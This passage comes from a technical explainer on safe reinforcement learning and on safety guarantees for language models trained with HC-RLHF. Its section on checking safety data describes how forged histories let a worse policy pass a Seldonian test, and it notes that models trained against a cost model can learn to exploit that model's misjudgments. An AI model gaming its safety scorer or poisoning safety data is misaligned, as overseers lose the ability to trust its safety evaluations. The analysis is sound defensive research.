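In experiments by As and colleagues, ActSafe used Gaussian processes on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. It incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that trusted the model's average prediction and an exploration method that ignored safety both incurred safety costs, but both ended up earning more reward than ActSafe. Because searching every plausible model would be intractable, the implementation sampled some possible trajectories, took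 the worst, and subtracted a large penalty from the score if that trajectory broke the safety limit.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for the sampling itself. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under every one of them. If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is probably close to the truth. The required number is approximately

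M ≈ ln(1/δ) × exp( d × (B²/2 + φ) )

where d is the number of quantities that describe the state, B bounds the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the user demands a closer match. With four quantities, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the clinic would need about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer are enough in practice. With fewer, however, the proof no longer applies, because a policy could be safe under every sampled model and unsafe in reality.

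SBSRL also assumes the user has at least one policy that is safe by some margin under every model that the initial error bound allows. SBSRL normally picks the policy with the highest predicted reward and explores only when that policy would provide too little information. Vignola and colleagues report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot.

### Fall back on a known safe policy

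In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) rely on a cautious prior policy that is safe under every model plausible at the start. This policy could come from a simulator or old data, and a clinic's old policy might work if it met this condition. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the limit, SOOPER takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

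Suppose the clinic limits expected time with dangerously low blood pressure to 10 hours per stay, and ignore the discounting of later harm. A patient has had 4 hours so far. A higher dose today, followed by a return to the prior policy, would add at most 5 hours. The total would be at most 9, so the patient gets the higher dose. By the next day, the patient has had 6 hours, and the same choice could add up to 4.5. The total could reach 10.5, so the patient gets the prior policy's dose.

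The calculation serves the same purpose as SNO-MDP's return check, but the algorithm returns to a policy rather than a place. SPIBB also falls back on an existing policy, but it does so when records are scarce rather than when harm approaches a limit.

SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model, where each simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The reward at that point is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there, so the new policy learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain outcomes encourages exploration. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER optimizes for reward from the first episode. Wendl and colleagues prove that its total regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of episodes, assuming normally distributed noise and known bounds on the smoothness and complexity of the dynamics.

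SOOPER kept average harm within the limit throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those used to train the prior policy, with five runs per task. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of any competing method that also stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled car learning to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while keeping average harm within the limit. The five runs on the car are encouraging but too few to check a small δ, since even five perfect runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

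A safe prior policy isn't always necessary. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) use a control barrier function, which scores how far a system is from danger. The user must know in advance that there is always an action that keeps this score from falling too fast. The controller takes such an action whenever it can certify one using the learned model. Otherwise, it tries the action with the most favourable plausible effect on the score and learns from the result.

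This method allows a few uncertified actions, but only while the system is far enough from danger to stay safe despite them. The proof requires measurements frequent enough to find a good action in time, and known limits on the system's speed and complexity. Capone and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. It suits physical systems that engineers understand well enough to write a barrier function, but a clinic would struggle to write one for a patient.

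### What takes the place of safety data

A Seldonian test approves a policy based on records of the actions that the policy would take. These exploration methods also approve some actions that nobody has tried, based partly on data and partly on what the user assumes at the start.

| Method | What it limits | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP | Harm in every state visited | Safe starting states, where each action leads, and the smoothness and complexity of harm |
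| CoLSafe-MDP | Harm in every state visited | Safe starting states, where each action leads, and the smoothness of harm |
| ActSafe | Expected harm per episode | Safe starting policies, and the smoothness and complexity of the dynamics |
| SBSRL | Expected harm per episode | An initial model with a bound on its error, and a policy that is safe throughout that bound |
| SOOPER | Expected harm per episode | A safe prior policy, and the smoothness and complexity of the dynamics |
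| Barrier function | Leaving the safe region | The barrier function, and the system's maximum speed and complexity |

The proof for CoLSafe-MDP assumes that the starting states are safe and uses the smoothness constant L to extend safety from each approved state to its neighbours. The error probability δ covers only random error in the measurements, not the chance that the user chose unsafe starting states or the wrong L.

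If a starting state is unsafe, the first action can do harm, and the algorithm may not correct the mistake. SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP assume that harm in the starting states is within the limit. They record this as an initial range of possible harm, which later measurements can only narrow, so they can keep treating a dangerous state as safe to return to. If the measurements clearly contradict the assumption, the range becomes empty, and a careful implementation should stop.

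Setting L too small makes the algorithm overconfident. If the clinic set L to 20 instead of 80, the first step would raise the dose from 0.1 to 0.53, which lowers blood pressure by 11.2 points on average. The clinic would discover the error only after treating patients at that dose.

The clinic also can't safely estimate L from the doses it has already tried. Between 0.1 and 0.2, this drug's effect rises at an average rate of only 12 points per unit of dose. If the clinic used L = 12, it would raise the dose from 0.2 to 0.82 and cause a fall of nearly 27 points. Harm often changes slowly within the safe region, so data from that region can make doses outside it look safer than they are.

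Setting L too high is safe but can stop exploration altogether. Suppose the drug comes only in steps of 0.1. Even the correct value of L, 80, adds 8 points for each step. With the earlier allowance of 1 point, the clinic could certify 0.2 but not 0.3. Even unlimited safety data would get it no further than 0.3, because the limit would then come from the assumption about L.

Murali and colleagues used the same L, 0.08, for randomly generated grids and for Martian terrain, which suggests they treated it as a setting rather than measuring it for each problem. Methods that use a Gaussian process also depend on the kernel and the complexity bound. If these describe the world as simpler than it is, the confidence ranges will be too narrow.

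### What survives in large neural networks

Gaussian processes are hard to scale to camera images or large datasets, so practical versions of ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER train an ensemble of neural networks instead. Where the networks disagree, the algorithms treat their predictions as uncertain. ActSafe and SOOPER add this disagreement, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted harm.

The safety guarantee still holds if the true dynamics always lie within the ensemble's stated uncertainty and the weight is large enough, but nobody has proved either condition for these networks. Because the networks all learn from the same data, they can all make the same wrong prediction, and the algorithm then adds almost nothing for uncertainty. As and colleagues treated the weight as an adjustable setting.

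ActSafe's version for camera images also began with 200,000 steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, because an untrained network cannot yet judge danger. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data collected. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the competing methods in a set of simulated robot tasks, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The experiment shows that the approach can greatly reduce harm once the model has some experience, but not that it is safe from the first step. A clinic could have such a warm-up period only in a simulator.

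SOOPER avoids an unsafe warm-up by starting with the prior policy. Its rule for switching back to that policy still works if the network overestimates future harm, but it can fail if the network underestimates it. The clinic may have years of records showing that its old policy is safe for the patients it usually treats that way. It has far fewer records of what happens when that policy takes over after several days of unfamiliar doses, which is when SOOPER relies on it.

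## Judge a claimed guarantee

A Seldonian guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and published guarantees look much the same whether the assumptions hold or not. Someone deciding whether to trust one can ask five questions:

1. Are the safety data accurate, and did everyone keep them out of the search and the tuning?
2. Is the confidence bound valid for scores distributed like these?
3. Does g measure the harm that matters?
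4. Will deployment resemble the data?
5. How often does the system return NSF, and what happens when it does?

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applies the Seldonian test to language models.

### How HC-RLHF works

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

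In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons. They then train the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. The method gives no probability that the finished model will meet that limit on new prompts.

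HC-RLHF makes two changes. During training, it uses a more pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K = 4t / √B + 2t / √m

Here τ is the user's threshold, B is the number of answers in a training batch, m is the number of prompts in the safety data, and t is the percentile used in the t bound. The developers chose the factors 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. A penalty enforces the constraint, and its weight rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under.

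The second change is a safety test after training. The candidate answers 4,000 held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the developers compute a t bound on the average cost with δ = 0.1. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm returns NSF.

This test avoids the clinic's main difficulty. The candidate policy can answer the prompts without hurting anyone, because its answers go only to the cost model. Every score therefore comes from the candidate's own answers, so the developers don't need importance weights.

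The pessimistic training constraint is much stricter than the test. With 4,000 prompts, the test adds only 0.02 standard deviations to the average. The corresponding figure in the constraint, K, is about 0.97 if B is the 32 answers that each processor handled at a time, or about 0.50 if B is the 128 answers across all four processors. A candidate that meets the constraint should therefore pass the test by a wide margin.

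With K = 0.97, the constraint also has the odd side effect of discouraging training from making an answer any safer once its cost is about one standard deviation below average, because a standard deviation counts spread in both directions.

### Check the safety data

HC-RLHF doesn't train the candidate on its safety prompts, but they could still leak in other ways. Developers should tune the factors in K without looking at results on the safety prompts. The cost model's training comparisons should also exclude those prompts, since the cost model may score answers to familiar prompts differently from answers to new ones.

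The proof also assumes that the recorded histories are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied how many fabricated histories it takes for a bad policy to pass a safety test. Their attacker knows everything about the test and adds fabricated histories to the safety data. The best attack is to add copies of a single history with the largest possible importance weight and the highest possible return.

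The experiments added fabricated histories to 1,500 genuine ones in each of two domains, a small gridworld and a diabetes simulator. The new policy had a lower return than the old one in both, 0.728 against 0.797 in the gridworld and 0.145 against 0.218 in the simulator. The safety tests used Hoeffding's inequality. With weighted importance sampling, one fabricated history was enough to make the worse policy pass. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49, or about 3% of the data.

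Weighted importance sampling fails so easily because a single enormous weight can outweigh all the others combined, so the estimate becomes the fabricated return. Ordinary importance sampling resists for longer only because Hoeffding's allowance is so large. Both the allowance and the effect of each false history are proportional to the largest weight, which cancels out. The attacker succeeds roughly when

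k / (n + k) > √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

where n is the number of genuine histories and k is the number of false ones. At δ = 0.05 and n = 1,500, this first happens at k = 49, which explains why both problems gave the same number. A tighter bound would normally give way sooner.

Ordinary mistakes can do similar damage. In the clinic, the dangerous mistake is to file a bleed on treatment B under treatment A. In the earlier betting test, each misfiled bleed multiplies the stake by 1.05 instead of 0.55, leaving it nearly twice as large as it should be. Five of them leave it about 25 times as large, so a test that should have ended with a stake of 1 passes.

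Ozisik and Thomas also propose a more robust algorithm, Panacea. The user states the largest number of false histories the data might contain and how far those histories may raise the lower bound on return. Panacea then caps the importance weights to keep the increase within that limit. With 1,500 genuine histories, up to 49 false ones, δ = 0.05 and an allowed increase of 0.1, their formula for ordinary importance sampling caps every weight at about 3.1.

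With that allowed increase, the bad policy never passed in either problem, even with 150 false histories. An allowed increase of 0.5 was too loose, because the bad policy passed after 59 false histories in the diabetes simulator and 68 in the gridworld. With weighted importance sampling and a stricter limit of 0.01, the bad policy passed in the simulator at the 65th false history instead of the first.

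In these experiments, Panacea received the exact number of false histories, which a real user would have to estimate. The cap can also reduce the weights of genuine histories, so the algorithm returns the old policy more often. As with other caps on weights, the clinic would have to apply this one to the rate of *not* bleeding.

### Check the bound

The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that the cost scores are normally distributed, so its guarantee is approximate. For an average over 4,000 graded scores, the approximation is probably good unless a few answers have extreme scores. The approximation would be much worse if g counted rare disasters, because the t test can then badly understate the risk.

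The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, but it requires a known range. A cost model's scores have no natural limits, so the developers would have to set them. If scores could run from −20 to 20, the allowance with 4,000 prompts would be about 0.68. Candidates well below the threshold could still pass with that allowance.

If each answer is either dangerous or not, the developers can use an exact binomial test. Suppose they accept a dangerous answer to at most 1 prompt in 1,000. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, a model passes the test if it gives one dangerous answer and fails if it gives two.

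It also helps to check the printed test against the definition of g. HC-RLHF defines g as the average cost minus τ, but its printed algorithm computes the bound from the raw costs and compares it with zero. This matches the definition only when τ = 0. With τ = −12, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass the printed test while far exceeding its limit. This is probably a notation error, but someone who copied the algorithm line by line would get an invalid test.

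### Check what g measures

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, the answer counts as harmless in training, in the safety test and in the paper's final check. Testing more prompts will not reveal the mistake.

Training can make these mistakes more common. The paper notes overoptimisation, a known problem with learned rewards in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The same could happen with costs, since a language model trained to lower its cost score may learn to write the kinds of answers that the cost model misjudges.

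The threshold τ is also a problem, because the cost model learns only from comparisons between pairs of answers, and its training loss depends only on their difference in score. Adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that push harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down, which helps separate them at zero. HC-RLHF omits these terms but still uses τ = 0 as the line between safe and harmful in its main experiments. Before setting τ, a developer would need people to judge some answers to see which scores correspond to real harm.

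A model can also meet a safety threshold on average while giving some unsafe answers. If 95% of answers score −5 and 5% score +20, the average is −3.75, which meets a threshold of zero. In the experiments, the cost model rated 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's answers unsafe.

The best evidence that doesn't rely on the cost model's scores comes from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which judged answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF side by side. The table gives the results for the two 3-billion-parameter models as percentages. The first four rows use 100 test prompts, and the last two use a set of prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and insults.

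| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 | Overall, sensitive topics | 28 | 55 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Overall, sensitive topics | 35 | 45 | 20 |

HC-RLHF did better in every row, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. If the two methods were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 49 to 33 about 10% of the time. For the helpfulness results, those figures are below 1%. The paper reports a similar pattern for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A comparison like this can show that one method does less harm than another, but not that either keeps harm below an acceptable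 limit.

To get a guarantee about harm itself, the developers could have people judge the candidate's answers to fresh prompts and run the safety test on those judgments. Showing at δ = 0.1 that at most 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful would take about 2,300 judged answers, with none harmful. So safety data can be scarce for language models too, even though prompts and scores are easy to get.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems by replacing the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole distributions. The new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost, so many mild answers cannot make up for a few terrible ones. Adding a constant to every cost score does not affect the comparison, so the arbitrary zero no longer matters, although the scores themselves can still be wrong.

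Other methods learn directly from people's judgments without fitting a reward model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two such algorithms and proves that they converge to a good solution at a known rate. But people then have to read answers from partly trained models, and those answers may be unsafe even if the final model is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore aims to keep every model that people see during training within the safety limits, with high probability. It caps the size of each training step according to how uncertain the estimates are. People also judge whether answers are safe in absolute terms, so the safety limit doesn't depend only on comparisons.

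*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy with a better average can still make some individuals worse off, which even an accurate measure of average harm can miss. In the clinic, treatment A causes bleeding in 5% of patients and B in 2%. If everyone who bleeds on B would also have bled on A, switching to B injures nobody who would otherwise have been fine. If none of them would have, the switch injures 2% of patients while sparing 5%. The value of g is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the records which is true because each patient receives only one treatment.

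### Check that deployment will resemble the data

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as during testing. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail, for instance if users learn to reword harmful requests to get past the model.

Even gradual change can break a guarantee. Suppose B's bleeding rate has risen steadily from 1% to 5% over five years, while A's has stayed at 5%. Pooled over the five years, B's rate is 3%, so "always B" looks much safer than the old policy. If the trend continues, B's rate will be 6% next year and the old policy's will be 5.1%, so "always B" will be unsafe at a tolerance of 0.005.

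Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, adapt the Seldonian test to this problem. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a forecast of the return instead of an average over the past:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate and the old policy would each have earned in every past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each series of estimates and extend it to the future episode of interest.
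3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, refit the curve, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies. This technique is called the wild bootstrap.
4. Deploy the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the old policy's.

One experiment tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons, and compared it with a safety test that assumed nothing was changing. The table shows how often each one broke the safety constraint, averaged over 1,000 settings of each algorithm. The target was at most 5%.

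| Speed of change | Test that assumes no change | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Fast change made the returns vary so much that the test often kept the old policy. Under slow change, the returns varied less, so the test approved policies that were about to become worse. A clinic therefore can't dismiss drift just because it is gradual. Without a safety test, the forecasting method broke the constraint in about 38% to 40% of cases when interests were changing.

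SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds. Its proof holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and the algorithm reuses safety data between tests. It earned less reward than the ordinary test when nothing changed, but more than twice as much under slow change. In a diabetes simulation where the patient's sensitivity to insulin varied, both methods earned about the same reward, but only SPIN stayed close to the 5% target.

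Forecasting takes more data than averaging. A straight-line forecast for the sixth year, fitted to five yearly averages, has 5.5 times the variance of the pooled average, so the clinic would need 5.5 times as many records for the same allowance.

SPIN also requires that returns change smoothly and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. Users who try to defeat a language model could violate both conditions, because they respond to the model itself and a phrase that works can spread suddenly. Chandak and colleagues say their method's safety is not assured when changes are sudden. A developer who expects sudden changes should keep sampling real prompts after release and testing the model on them, with an error allowance that covers the repeated tests.

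A policy may also have to work in environments it wasn't trained on. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms that train on some environments and give probabilistic guarantees for unseen ones. These guarantees require the unseen environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones.

For this kind of guarantee, the number of environments matters more than the number of records. A company that tests a dosing policy on 10,000 patients at three hospitals may learn a lot about those hospitals, but it has only three observations of how hospitals differ. To show with 95% confidence that the policy would be unsafe in at most 10% of similar hospitals, it would need to test the policy at 29 randomly chosen hospitals and find it safe at all of them, even if it could judge safety at each hospital without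 error.

Good results in training don't guarantee safety. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, found that agents that performed perfectly in their training environments could fail dangerously in new ones. In a gridworld, averaging several models and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions greatly reduced the number of catastrophes. Similar methods didn't help significantly in CoinRun, a more complex game, but disagreement between the models helped to predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, which could give a person time to intervene.

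### Check how often the test rejects a candidate

To check HC-RLHF's guarantee, its developers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They then measured each resulting model's average cost on a large held-out set of prompts. None of the models was unsafe by the cost model's scores.

Zero failures in 30 independent trials means the true failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. The resampled sets overlap, so the trials are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

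All 30 candidates passed the safety test, which is unsurprising given the size of K. The developers would have ended up with the same 30 models without the test, so the experiment shows that the training produced low-cost models but not that the test can catch a bad one.

A more demanding experiment would require no retraining. The developers could score one model's answers to 100,000 prompts and set τ slightly below the average score, so that the model is barely unsafe. They could then repeatedly draw 4,000 of the scores and run the test on each sample. A valid test should pass the model in no more than about 10% of the draws.

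A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using Llama 3.2 with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Both methods produced a safe model at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. The developers ran one trial at each threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate.

This comparison also doesn't show how much the safety test contributed, because HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF use different training constraints too. A developer could run the same test on a model trained with Safe RLHF and get the same guarantee. At −9 and −12, the test would probably have returned NSF. It would be more useful to compare how often each kind of training produces a model that passes, and how helpful those models are.

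Finally, the user should ask what happens after the algorithm returns NSF. The guarantee counts NSF as safe, and the paper suggests that a practitioner might then go back to a base model. But when GPT-4o mini compared Llama 3.2 before and after HC-RLHF on 100 prompts, it judged the HC-RLHF version more harmless on 85 and the starting model more harmless on only 7. A developer who released the starting model after an NSF might therefore release the more harmful of the two.
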